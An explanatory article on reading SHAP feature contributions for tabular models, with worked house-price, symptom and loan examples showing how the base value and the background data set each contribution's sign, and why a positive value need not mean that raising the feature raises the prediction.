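# How to read Shapley values as contributions above or below a base value, and where their signs mislead

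## What is a feature's Shapley value, and why do the values add up to the prediction?

A regression model on tabular data takes one row of a table and returns a number, such as the estimated price of a house. The table's columns, such as the house's size and age, are the model's features. A linear model with a handful of coefficients is easy to inspect, but many models add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, and reading the trees won't show why one house got a higher estimate than another. Shapley values explain something narrower, which is why the prediction for one row differs from the model's average prediction. They divide that difference among the features, giving each a signed number, and the numbers add up to the difference.

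The *explained row* is the row under study. The *background data* is the set of rows it is compared with, often the training set or a sample from it. The *base value* is the model's average prediction over the background data, so it can change with the choice of background data. A feature's *contribution* is its Shapley value for the explained row, in the units of the model's output. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the name of both the family of methods and the software package that compute these numbers. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) lists finance, advertising and medicine among the fields where SHAP is widely used.

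### The value function

Measuring how far a feature moved a prediction requires a prediction made without that feature. Most trained models can't make one because they require an input for every feature. The Shapley method therefore uses a *value function*, v(S), which gives the model's prediction when only the features in the set S are known.

A common rule for computing v(S) keeps the explained row's values for the features in S and takes the values of all the other features from a row of the background data. Running the model on one such hybrid row for each background row and averaging the outputs gives v(S). Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, call Shapley values computed this way marginal. The conditional rule instead fills in the other features with values that fit the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive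 Feature Attribution*, note that the two rules agree only when the features are independent.

Both rules give the same v(S) in two cases. When S contains every feature, no values need to be filled in, so v(S) is the prediction for the explained row. When S is empty, every value comes from the background data, so v(S) is the base value.

### The formula

The formula comes from game theory, where the features are players. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. To find what one employee is worth, compare the profit with her and without her, and do it for every possible group of colleagues, because she may add a lot beside some of them and little beside others. Her Shapley value is a weighted average of these differences. With d features in place of the employees, the contribution of feature i is

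φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1).

The last bracket is the step, which is how much the average prediction changes when feature i becomes known and the features in S are already known. If the d features become known one at a time, there are d! possible orders. The fraction in front is the share of these orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! such orders, because the features in S can come in any order before i and the rest can come in any order after it.

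Three features can be added in six orders. A given feature comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in two, once after each of the other features. The formula therefore gives a weight of 1/3 to the change the feature makes when added first, 1/3 to the change when added last, and 1/6 to each of the two changes when added second.

Feature i's contribution is the change in the average prediction when feature i becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features can become known one at a time. These orders are used only for the calculation, because the model receives all the features at once.

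Shapley values average over every order in which the features can become known, because hiding one feature at a time can miss their contributions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) illustrate this with the logical expression (1 OR 1) in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. Earlier methods hid one value at a time and measured the change in the result. Hiding either 1 changes nothing, because the other still guarantees a result of 1, so both inputs look irrelevant even though nothing else produced the result. The Shapley calculation starts with both values hidden. If each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of a result of 1 is 3/4. Whichever value becomes known first raises that chance to 1, a contribution of 1/4, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each value contributes 1/8, and these contributions add up to the 1/4 increase.

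### Fever and cough, in both orders

In the opposite pattern, neither input raises the score without the other. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example, a tree that models disease risk from two symptoms. After some rounding, the score is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. Each of the four leaves holds the same number of patients, so each symptom is present in half the patients, independently of the other. The base value is the average score, (80 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 20.

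For a patient with both fever and cough, the score is 80 when both symptoms are known. If only one is known, the other is equally likely to be present, which gives a score of 80, or absent, which gives 0, so the average score is 40.

| Order in which the symptoms become known | Average score along the way | Step for fever | Step for cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 20, 40, 80 | +20 | +40 |
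| Cough, then fever | 20, 40, 80 | +40 | +20 |
| Average over both orders | | +30 | +30 |

The symptom that comes second raises the prediction more because it completes the pair. Each symptom comes second in one of the two orders, so both get a contribution of +30, and 20 + 30 + 30 = 80. The SHAP documentation shows the software's results for a tree of the same shape, with outputs of 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 80. The base value is 0.25 and each contribution is 0.375, which are the numbers above divided by 80.

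The same tree gives other patients different contributions. For someone with neither symptom, learning that the first is absent lowers the score from 20 to 0, and learning about the second changes nothing. Each feature therefore averages −10 over the two orders, and 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. For a patient with a fever and no cough, the fever-first order has steps of +20 for fever and −40 for cough. The cough-first order has steps of −20 for cough and 0 for fever. The averages are +10 for fever and −30 for cough, and 20 + 10 − 30 = 0. Cough has a contribution even though the patient isn't coughing, because "no cough" is also a value of that feature.

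The even split for the patient with both symptoms also seems to match what people do unprompted. Lundberg and colleagues showed the tree to 34 participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, told them that a patient's risk had risen from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms as they saw best. Equal shares were the most common answer. Fewer people gave more to fever, which comes first in the tree, and fewer still gave more to cough. This gives the formula some support, but the group was small and the case was about as easy and symmetrical as one could design.

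### Why the contributions add up

In all of these cases the base value and the contributions summed to the prediction. They always do, and the proof takes a few lines. Take three features and let them become known in the order 1, 2, 3. The steps are

v({1}) − v(∅)

v({1, 2}) − v({1})

v({1, 2, 3}) − v({1, 2})

where ∅ is the empty set. Now add them. The value v({1}) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does v({1, 2}). Both cancel, which leaves v({1, 2, 3}) − v(∅). The first of these is the prediction for the explained row and the second is the base value, so the steps of this one order add up to the prediction minus the base value.

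Another order passes through other intermediate values, but they cancel in the same way and leave the same difference. Each contribution is the average of a feature's steps over all the orders, so the contributions together equal the average of the orders' totals. Every total is the same number. Hence, for any number of features,

base value + sum of all contributions = prediction

This is the *sum property*. Game theorists call it efficiency, Lundberg and Lee (2017) call it local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and other writers call it completeness.

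The proof uses only the value function's output when no features are known and when all of them are, so it holds for trees, linear models and neural networks, whichever rule fills in the absent features. For the same reason, a correct total is rather weak evidence that it is divided sensibly among the features. Adding the features in any single order also produces contributions with the correct total.

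An older method for trees, by Ando Saabas, in effect uses a single order. It follows the explained row's path down the tree and credits each split's feature with the change in average output. The fever-and-cough tree splits on fever first, so fever gets +20 and cough gets +40. Lundberg and colleagues then alter the model so that a cough by itself adds to the score. The patient with both symptoms now scores 90 and the average is 25, which fits an extra 10 points for everyone who coughs. The altered tree splits on cough first, so Saabas's method gives cough +25 and fever +40. The total is still correct (25 + 25 + 40 = 90), but cough's credit has dropped from 40 to 25 even though cough now matters more. Cough's Shapley value rises from +30 to +35, and fever's stays at +30.

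What excludes the one-order split is the rest of the axioms, the conditions that a fair division should meet. Štrumbelj and Kononenko list them in their game-theoretic form:

- *Symmetry*: if two features change v by the same amount whatever else is known, they get equal contributions. The split into 20 and 40 already fails here.
- *Dummy*: if a feature never changes v, its contribution is zero.
- *Additivity*: if one value function is the sum of two others, each contribution is the sum of the two corresponding ones. This lets software treat a forest one tree at a time and add up the results.

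Shapley proved that the formula above is the only one that satisfies these three properties and the sum property. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from the sum property and two others, *missingness* and *consistency*. Missingness means that an absent feature has a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's step grows or stays the same whatever else is known, that feature's contribution cannot fall. Saabas's method violated consistency when cough's contribution fell from 40 to 25.

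Shapley values are unique only for a given value function. A different rule for handling absent features changes that function and gives different contributions that satisfy the same axioms. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential choice in the method.

### Linear models, and a house

For a linear model the averaging over orders drops out. Write the model as

f(x) = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ

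with an intercept β₀ and a coefficient βⱼ for each feature, and let μⱼ be the mean of feature j in the background data. Fill in absent features from the background data without regard to the known ones. Because the model is linear, averaging its outputs over the background rows is the same as putting in the means, so

v(S) = β₀ + (sum of βⱼxⱼ over the known features) + (sum of βⱼμⱼ over the absent ones)

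When feature i becomes known, a single term changes, from βᵢμᵢ to βᵢxᵢ. The step is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), and it is the same whatever S contains. An average of identical steps is that step, which gives

contribution = coefficient × (value − background mean)

The base value is v(∅) = β₀ + Σ βⱼμⱼ, the model's prediction for a row made up of the means.

Suppose a model of house prices, in thousands, is

price = 100 + 2 × size − 1 × age

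and the background data have a mean size of 100 square metres and a mean age of 30 years. The base value is 100 + 200 − 30 = 270. Now take a house of size 90 and age 10. Its size contributes 2 × (90 − 100) = −20 and its age contributes −1 × (10 − 30) = +20. The sum is 270 − 20 + 20 = 270, and putting the house straight into the model gives 100 + 180 − 10 = 270 as well.

The prediction equals the base value although neither contribution is zero. The sum property fixes only the total of the contributions, so individual contributions can be large and still cancel.

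Lundberg and Lee's linear formula gives the same contributions but uses the intercept alone as the base value. The base value and contributions then add up to the prediction only if the terms βⱼμⱼ sum to zero, as they do when every feature has a mean of zero. In the house model, the intercept is 100 and the contributions are −20 and +20, so the total is 100, which differs from the prediction by 170.

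### Where the method came from

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game with several players, with applications in economic and political models. Statisticians later used it to divide importance among correlated variables in linear regression by retraining the model on every possible subset of the features.

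Štrumbelj and Kononenko had also used retraining in earlier work, but in 2010 they instead kept one trained classifier and averaged its output over all possible values of the hidden features. They weighted each value equally and used no background data in today's sense. They defined a feature's contribution as an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, then proved that this definition leads to Shapley's formula.

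Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP in 2017. They showed that six existing explanation methods all describe a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature. They argued that any of these methods that departs from Shapley's formula must violate the sum property or consistency. One of the six was LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single prediction.

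The exact formula is hard to use in practice because it needs v(S) for every subset of features, and twenty features have just over a million subsets. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead sampled orders at random, separately for each feature. These estimates can add up to slightly more or less than the correct total, and Chen and colleagues describe a correction that spreads the discrepancy evenly over the features. Methods that follow each sampled order from beginning to end don't need the correction, because the steps cancel within every order, as in the proof. For tree models, Lundberg and colleagues found a method that avoids both sampling and exponential computation time. They reported explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten, over 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

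### Reading a waterfall or force plot

The SHAP package usually shows the contributions for one row as a chart of their sum. The chart described in SHAP's *waterfall plot* starts at the bottom with the base value, and each line above it shows one feature's contribution. A red bar moves the total right by a positive contribution, a blue bar moves it left by a negative one, and the top bar ends at the prediction. Grey text beside each feature's name gives its value in that row. The chart has at most ten lines by default, so if there are more features, the smallest contributions share a line.

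SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* gives a small example with one positive and one negative contribution. The model outputs 1 for anyone who is young or female, and the explained row is a young boy. The base value is 0.76. Being young contributes +0.385 and not being female contributes −0.145. The chart shows the smaller bar first, so the total goes from 0.76 down to 0.615 and then up to 1.0.

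A stop such as 0.615 is a running total of contributions, and generally not the model's prediction with one feature known. For the patient with fever and cough, the chart runs from 20 to 50 to 80, but the average score with one symptom known is 40. The 50 is the base value of 20 plus a contribution of 30, which is already an average over both orders. The house is an exception because its model is linear. Its chart passes through 250 or 290, depending on which bar comes first, and these are the average predictions with only the size or only the age known.

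A force plot puts the same numbers on one horizontal line. Red bars, for features that raise the prediction, lie end to end on the left. Blue bars, for features that lower it, lie on the right, and the two groups meet at the prediction. The total length of the red bars minus that of the blue bars equals the prediction minus the base value. For the young boy, this is 0.385 − 0.145 = 0.24, the difference between the base value of 0.76 and the prediction of 1. For the house, a red bar of 20 and a blue bar of 20 cancel out, so they meet at the base value of 270.

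In both charts, colour shows the sign of the contribution. In the package's summary plots, which show many rows at once, colour shows the feature's value instead. Lundberg and colleagues describe red as marking a high value and blue a low one.

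## What is the base value, and how does it decide which contributions are positive?

Every contribution starts counting from the base value, so its sign depends on which rows went into the background data. Take the house of 90 square metres and 10 years again, with its predicted price of 270. Against a town where the mean size is 100 and the mean age is 30, its size contributed −20 and its age +20. Now compare it with a new estate of small houses, where the mean size is 80 and the mean age is 5. The model is still price = 100 + 2 × size − 1 × age, which gives

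base value = 100 + 2 × 80 − 5 = 255

contribution of size = 2 × (90 − 80) = +20

contribution of age = −1 × (10 − 5) = −5

and 255 + 20 − 5 = 270. The model, the house and the prediction are the same as before, yet both signs have flipped. The house is small and fairly new for the town, but large and rather old for the estate.

In a linear model, a feature's contribution changes sign whenever the background mean moves from one side of the row's value for that feature to the other. The new background raised the contribution of size by 40 and lowered that of age by 25. The contributions therefore rose by 15 in total, and the base value fell by the same amount. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background data changes the quantity that the software estimates, so neither set of numbers is a poor estimate of the other. Sarpong and Commey reduce the choice of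 reference to the question "Compared to what?", and a sign has no meaning without an answer.

### Four numbers that can pass for the base value

The base value is a mean of predictions. It is easy to confuse with the mean of the observed target, the prediction for an average row, or a typical prediction. A model with one feature can show how they differ. Suppose a model predicts price = size² / 50, so an extra square metre adds more to the price of a large house than a small one. The background data consists of four houses.

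| Size | Predicted price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72 | 80 |
| 80 | 128 | 120 |
| 100 | 200 | 210 |
| 160 | 512 | 530 |

The base value is the mean prediction, 228. The mean sale price is 235. The average house has a size of 100, and the model predicts 200 for it. The median prediction, halfway between the two middle ones, is 164.

A prediction below the base value isn't necessarily lower than usual. For example, a house of 105 square metres gets a prediction of 220.5, which is 7.5 below the base value of 228, so its size contributes −7.5. The house is larger than the average and larger than three of the four background houses, and in this model price always rises with size. The contribution is still negative because one very large background house raises the mean prediction, which is the base value.

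Some of these numbers are equal in special cases. A linear regression fitted by least squares with an intercept has errors that sum to zero over its training rows, so its mean prediction over those rows equals the mean target. This isn't guaranteed for other models, or for the same regression on other rows. The prediction for the average row equals the mean prediction if the model is linear, but usually not if it has curves or interactions. The base value need not equal the median.

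In *Shap explanation of XGBoost Classifier*, a forum user asks why the base value, converted to a probability, differs from the mean of the training target. One reason is that the base value is an average of predictions rather than targets. Another is that this model's explainer averages log-odds, and converting that average to a probability doesn't give the average probability.

In real data, the average prediction can be far from a typical one. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, explained a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The average prediction was 0.24, but over half of the reference rows belonged to a group whose average was only 0.04. The person whose prediction they explained scored about 0.06, far below the base value but slightly above that group's average.

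### One comparison for each background row

In the marginal version, which fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, each contribution is an average. Merrick and Taly prove that it equals the mean of the contributions computed against each background row separately. Suppose the town consists of two houses, one of 80 square metres and 50 years, the other of 120 square metres and 10 years. The model prices them at 210 and 330. Against the first, the explained house gets +20 for size and +40 for age. Against the second, it gets −60 for size and 0 for age. The averages are −20 for size and +20 for age, as before, but size raises the price in one comparison and lowers it by more in the other.

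Merrick and Taly found the same mixture in the income model. They computed contributions against many single rows, then sorted the rows into five clusters with similar results. These are the figures for the whole data and for the three largest clusters:

| | All rows | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rows | 100% | 10.2% | 55.3% | 28.0% |
| Average prediction | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
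| Education | −0.01 | −0.15 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Marital status | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| Relationship | −0.04 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Capital gain | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Age | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The person whose prediction is being explained had many years of education. Education lowers the prediction by 0.15 compared with cluster 1 and raises it by 0.08 compared with cluster 4, but over all rows its contribution is only −0.01. Differences between the clusters are expected, because the clustering algorithm looked for groups with different contributions. Still, the table shows that the overall figure combines comparisons with opposite signs.

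Averaging also gives little credit to a value that most background rows share. Merrick and Taly use a toy hiring model for a moving company, which recommends only men who lift well. Of the applicants, 90% are men, half are men who lift well, and no women lift well. For a man who lifts well, the prediction is 1 and the base value is 0.5. Lifting well contributes 0.45 and being male only 0.05, although the model requires both. Someone checking the model for discrimination might find the 0.05 reassuring. But if the same man is compared with a hypothetical woman who lifts well, being male contributes the full 1.

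### What speaks for each reference

A reference can be a large body of rows, one row, or an artificial point. The linear house model gives a different account for each:

| Reference | Base value | Size | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town (mean size 100, mean age 30) | 270 | −20 | +20 |
| The new estate (mean size 80, mean age 5) | 255 | +20 | −5 |
| The house next door (size 90, age 40) | 240 | 0 | +30 |
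| All zeros | 100 | +180 | −10 |
| A neutral point at a price of 300 | 300 | −45 | +15 |

*All training rows* are the usual choice, and a reasonable one if the question is how a case differs from the population the model learned from. Chen and colleagues prefer a distribution of rows to any single row because a neutral row may not exist. *RelShap* (2026) reports that choosing the training rows or the full dataset makes a negligible difference if their distributions match. That finding doesn't help with choosing between the town and the estate, because they are different populations.

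The drawback is that rows unlike the explained one also affect its SHAP values. *VARSHAP* (2025) reports an experiment that changed the relationship between features and target in one group of rows, far from the explained row. The SHAP value of the explained row's second feature went from positive to negative. The same pattern appeared with the true functions in place of trained networks, so training noise wasn't the cause. A comparison with all rows ought to change when the model treats many of them differently, but the change will mislead a user who wants to know how the model behaves near one row.

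*A single row* gives the most concrete comparison, such as why this house is worth 30 more than the one next door. It also takes little compute, since the model runs only once for each set of known features. But a feature with the same value in both rows gets zero, however heavily the model relies on it, and here age gets the whole difference. The contributions would change if a different neighbour were used.

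An all-zeros baseline is easy to program but often hard to justify. In the house model, it represents a new house with no floor area. Every real house has a floor area above zero, so size gets a positive contribution for every house, even the smallest in town. Recoding a category can also change what zero represents.

*The mean row* gives the same result as using all the rows if the model is linear, with a fraction of the computation. In other models it can be a poor substitute. With the squared-size model, the base value would be 200 instead of 228, and the house of 105 square metres would get +20.5 instead of −7.5. The mean row may also describe nobody. Chen and colleagues give the example of a mean person who is half female and half male. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference point, and choosing zero, the mean or the median can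 fundamentally shift the attributions.

Weighting every possible value equally, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in 2010, fills the reference with improbable rows, even though it looks impartial. When Merrick and Taly tried this on the income model, the average prediction rose to 0.82 and capital gain's contribution was −0.79. That is slightly larger in size than the whole difference of about −0.75 between the person's prediction and the average, because the other contributions were small and mostly positive. The person had no capital gain, like over 90% of the people in the data. A value drawn evenly from the full range is almost never exactly zero, so the explanation compared this person with imaginary people who almost all had capital gains.

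*A neutral output level* is a base value chosen from the decision instead of the data. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, call a prediction neutral if the user decides one way above it and another way below it. Suppose a lender orders a second valuation for every house priced above 300. For a house priced at 270, the lender would naturally ask what keeps it 30 below the threshold.

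Infinitely many combinations of size and age give a price of 300, so the method needs a rule for picking one. Izzo and colleagues set each feature to the same percentile p of its own distribution, or to the mirror-image percentile, 100 − p, if its coefficient is negative. They raise p, which raises the output, until the output reaches the neutral level. If sizes in the town are spread evenly from 50 to 150 square metres and ages from 10 to 50 years, this happens at the 62.5th percentile for size, which is 112.5 square metres, and the 37.5th for age, which is 25 years. The price there is 100 + 225 − 25 = 300. The contributions for the explained house are then −45 for size and +15 for age.

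Izzo and colleagues tested the idea on neural-network classifiers with a threshold of 0.5, using 100 synthetic datasets and one on credit card defaults. As they replaced more features with reference values, only the neutral reference moved the output steadily to 0.5, the boundary between the classes. Their method was almost bound to do well on this test, because they chose the reference to give 0.5. In a second test, they removed the features ranked as most important, retrained the model and measured the loss in performance. Averaging over the data did best on the synthetic sets and the neutral reference did best on the credit data, so neither ranked features clearly better. They left regression to future work, and the computation needed to search for a neutral reference grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. Applying the idea to regression also requires an actual threshold,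 which many price estimates don't have.

### Fitting the group to the question

Merrick and Taly want the person who asks for the explanation to choose the reference deliberately. They draw on psychology research, according to which people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If a student asks why an essay got a B+, the useful comparison is with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, not with every essay.

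The paper's main example is a loan application. The model estimates the risk of default, and the lender accepts the 15% of applications with the lowest scores. A borrower with a high income is rejected with a score of 0.28. Most applications in the data were also rejected, so comparing this one with them can't show how it differs from the accepted ones.

| Reference | Base value | Recently opened accounts | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
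|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.14 | +0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

(The model's fifth feature accounts for most of the remainder.) Recently opened accounts rank first in both comparisons. From the comparison with all applications, the borrower would conclude that credit score, income and debt had nothing to do with the rejection. In the comparison with accepted applications, all three raise the estimated risk. The second comparison is better for someone deciding what to work on before applying again, although it doesn't guarantee that changing those features would reverse the decision.

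The choice of group matters just as much in medicine. *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) scores heart risk by adding two measurements. In the cohort, cholesterol, measured relative to the recommended limit, is spread evenly from −1 to 2, and blood sugar from 0 to 3, so their means are 0.5 and 1.5. A patient with 0 for both gets contributions of −0.5 for cholesterol and −1.5 for blood sugar. (A blood sugar of 0 is unrealistic but simplifies the arithmetic.) The model treats the two measurements identically and the patient's values are equal, so the contributions differ only because the cohort means do. In a healthier cohort with a mean cholesterol of −0.5, the same reading would contribute +0.5. A doctor who took the minus sign to mean "healthy" would be misreading it, because it shows only that the patient's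 measurement is below the cohort mean.

Ter-Minassian and colleagues conclude that the reference distribution should follow from the clinical question. Their detailed advice is about how to fill in absent features, such as using the marginal version to check whether a model responds to a patient's sex. Chen and colleagues give the example of asking why an older man has a certain risk of death relative to other older men. Such a comparison removes what the group has in common. Every row in the background is male, so sex contributes zero in the marginal version, and age has less to explain than it would in the general population. This helps a doctor see what is unusual about the patient, but it would be a bad way to find out whether the model uses sex.

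Software can also pick the comparison group. In *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025), the background for each anomaly consists of the rows most similar to it, so the explanation focuses on how the anomaly differs from comparable readings. But a company that wants a feature to look harmless can search for a background that makes it look that way. *RelShap* cites work by Laberge and colleagues showing that a manipulated background can substantially distort SHAP explanations. Naming the comparison group next to the numbers won't prevent this, but it lets readers question the choice.

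### Where software gets the base value

Many users never choose a reference because the software does it for them. For tree models, SHAP's TreeExplainer takes background data as an optional argument. If the user supplies rows, it fills in absent features from them. If not, it uses the model's stored counts of how many training rows went down each path of the trees, so the training set serves as the reference. SHAP has chosen between these two methods automatically since version 0.47, released in March 2025. RAPIDS, a set of libraries for graphics processors, does the same, and Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP* describes both methods.

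One argument therefore changes both the comparison group and the rule for absent features. If one analyst passes the rows of the new estate and another passes nothing, they can get contributions with opposite signs for the same house from the same tree model.

SHAP may not use all the background data a user supplies. According to its documentation, the component that usually handles tabular backgrounds keeps at most 100 rows by default and draws a random sample from anything larger. For years it did so without a message. CloseChoice (2024) proposed a change to the package, *improve transparency concerning background samples*, that would add a warning. Another developer thought a visible warning excessive for something that happens in most runs. In the same discussion, a user reported that TreeExplainer cut the background to 100 rows whatever he tried. CloseChoice, a maintainer of the package,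 replied that it shouldn't and asked for a reproducible example. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) show that version 0.52, released on 28 May, instead added a message at the "info" level, which Python hides by default.

The sample can shift the base value enough to puzzle people. *SHAP values for linear model different from those calculated manually* describes a linear model of house prices whose contributions didn't match coefficient × (value − mean). The user had taken the mean of the full data, where scaled median income averages 0.232, but SHAP had used its own sample, where it averages 0.227. This difference changes little for most rows, but it flips the sign of the income contribution for a district with an income of 0.230, which lies between the two means.

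Boosting libraries, which build a model by adding up many small trees, can compute contributions without the SHAP package. XGBoost's *Prediction* describes an output with one more column than the model has features. This last column holds the base value, and the row adds up to the prediction only if it is included. An example in an older R manual, XGBoost's *predict.xgb.Booster.Rd*, labels the column "BIAS". CatBoost's *ShapValues* describes its own last column as the average prediction given no knowledge about the object. LightGBM users don't supply background data either, because the software infers it from the trees' record of training, as SHAP's *Census income classification with LightGBM* explains.

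The word "bias" can lead readers to confuse the base value with base_score, the constant XGBoost starts from. According to XGBoost's *Intercept*, XGBoost estimates this constant from the targets before it fits any trees. The trees then add corrections to it. If base_score is 268 and the trees subtract 13 on average over the background data, the base value is 255. Someone who counts the contributions from 268 will be off by 13 for every row.

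If the user gives the R package kernelshap no background data and asks it to explain at least 50 rows, it draws the background from those rows. A bank that requests explanations only for its rejected applicants will then compare them with each other. A debt ratio that is high for borrowers in general but ordinary among rejected applicants could get a contribution near zero, or even a negative one, which would make it appear to have helped the applicant.

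The contributions add up correctly from whatever base value the software used, so checking their sum won't reveal any of this. An analyst can instead compare the base value, which SHAP stores as expected_value, with the model's mean prediction over the group she has in mind. For the house, if she expected 255 and found 270, she would know that the signs are relative to the town's mean prediction, not the estate's.

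## Does a positive value mean that raising the feature raises the prediction?

No, not even in the linear house model. With the town as background, the house's age of 10 years contributes +20 to its predicted price, although the coefficient of age is −1, so each extra year lowers the prediction by 1. The contribution is positive because the house is 20 years newer than the town's average. If the owner read the +20 as a reason to wait ten years, the prediction would fall from 270 to 260, and the contribution of age from +20 to +10.

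A feature's *local slope* is the rate at which the prediction changes when that feature of the explained row rises slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model it equals the coefficient and is the same for every row. The contribution is the coefficient times the value's distance from the background mean, so its sign depends on two things:

| | Value above the background mean | Value below the background mean |
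|---|---|---|
| Positive coefficient (size) | + (large house) | − (small house) |
| Negative coefficient (age) | − (old house) | + (new house) |

A positive contribution can come from a high value of a feature that raises the price or from a low value of one that lowers it. To tell these apart, a reader has to know whether the value is above or below the feature's mean. A waterfall plot shows the row's value but not the mean.

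Another common reading is that the prediction would have been lower without this value. For a linear model that is right, since giving the house the town's mean age of 30 lowers its price by exactly 20. It is also right on average for any *additive* model, which adds up separate functions of single features. If g is the function for one feature, the marginal version gives

contribution = g(value) − (average of g over the background data)

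Replacing a feature's value with random draws from the background data changes the prediction, on average, by the negative of that feature's contribution, but this doesn't hold when features interact.

### When the effect of a feature curves

Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, study people who change their data in response to an explanation, such as drivers who want a cheaper insurance quote. One of their examples is the model

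f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂²

for a person with x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4 who wants a lower score. The local slope of x₂ is −2 × 4 = −8, so raising x₂ helps. The model is additive, so the contribution of x₂ is −16 plus the average of x₂² in the population. If x₂ is spread evenly from 2 to 5, that average is 13 and the contribution is −3. If x₂ is spread evenly from 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the contribution is +12. The person should raise x₂ in both populations, but the sign of the contribution differs.

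This case still resembles the linear one, because the prediction falls steadily as x₂ rises from 2 to 8 and the sign depends on whether 4 is high or low in the population. The dividing point is the square root of the average square of x₂, so it lies slightly above the mean. It is about 3.6 in one population and 5.3 in the other.

The sign is more misleading when the prediction curve has a peak. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the one-feature model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of (x − 1)² is 2, so the base value is 0. A person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2 and a contribution of +2. The curve peaks at x = 1, so any change in x would lower the score. But a person who knows that 1 is above average and that the contribution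 is positive might conclude from the linear table that a higher x would raise it. At x = 1.5, the contribution is still +1.75, although the local slope is −1.

### When features interact

Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂. Their background means are 1 and 3, so the base value is 3. The row being explained is (2, −1), and its prediction is −2.

| Order in which the features become known | Average prediction along the way | Step for x₁ | Step for x₂ |
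|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 3, 6, −2 | +3 | −8 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 3, −1, −2 | −1 | −4 |
| Average over both orders | | +1 | −6 |

The contribution of x₁ is +1, but raising x₁ from 2 to 3 lowers the prediction from −2 to −3, and setting x₁ to its mean of 1 raises the prediction to −1. So the plus sign here doesn't mean that raising x₁ raises the prediction, or that the prediction is higher than it would be with x₁ at its mean.

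The algebra shows where the plus comes from. With μ₁ and μ₂ for the means,

contribution of x₁ = (x₁ − μ₁) × (x₂ + μ₂) / 2

In this model the slope of the prediction with respect to x₁ equals x₂, which is −1 in the explained row and 3 in a typical row. The Shapley calculation averages over two orders, using the typical value of x₂ when x₁ comes first and the row's own value when x₁ comes second, so its effective slope is (−1 + 3) / 2 = +1. But raising x₁ in this row lowers the prediction, because x₂ stays at −1.

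Kumar and colleagues analyse the product of any number of independent features that all have a mean of zero. The average prediction stays at zero until the last feature is known, so every feature gets an equal share of the prediction. For the row (2, 3, −1), the prediction is −6 and each of the three contributions is −2. The local slopes are −3, −2 and +6, so increasing the third feature would raise the prediction, while increasing either of the others would lower it. The contributions don't show this difference because they all take the sign of the prediction.

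### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no rule can use the contributions to correctly determine whether raising a feature raises the prediction for every model in a rich class.

They treat the question as a statistical test. Fix the explained row, the background data, a feature j and a distance δ. Let F₀ be the models whose prediction follows one given pattern while feature j moves within δ of its value, for example rising at a certain rate. Let F₁ be the models that follow some other pattern there, such as falling. A user sees only the contributions φ and applies a rule h, which gives the probability of answering "F₁". Two numbers measure the rule in its worst case:

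specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ) over all models in F₀

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ) over all models in F₁

The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the contributions and answers "F₁" with probability 0.5 gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. No rule based on the contributions can guarantee more than 1.

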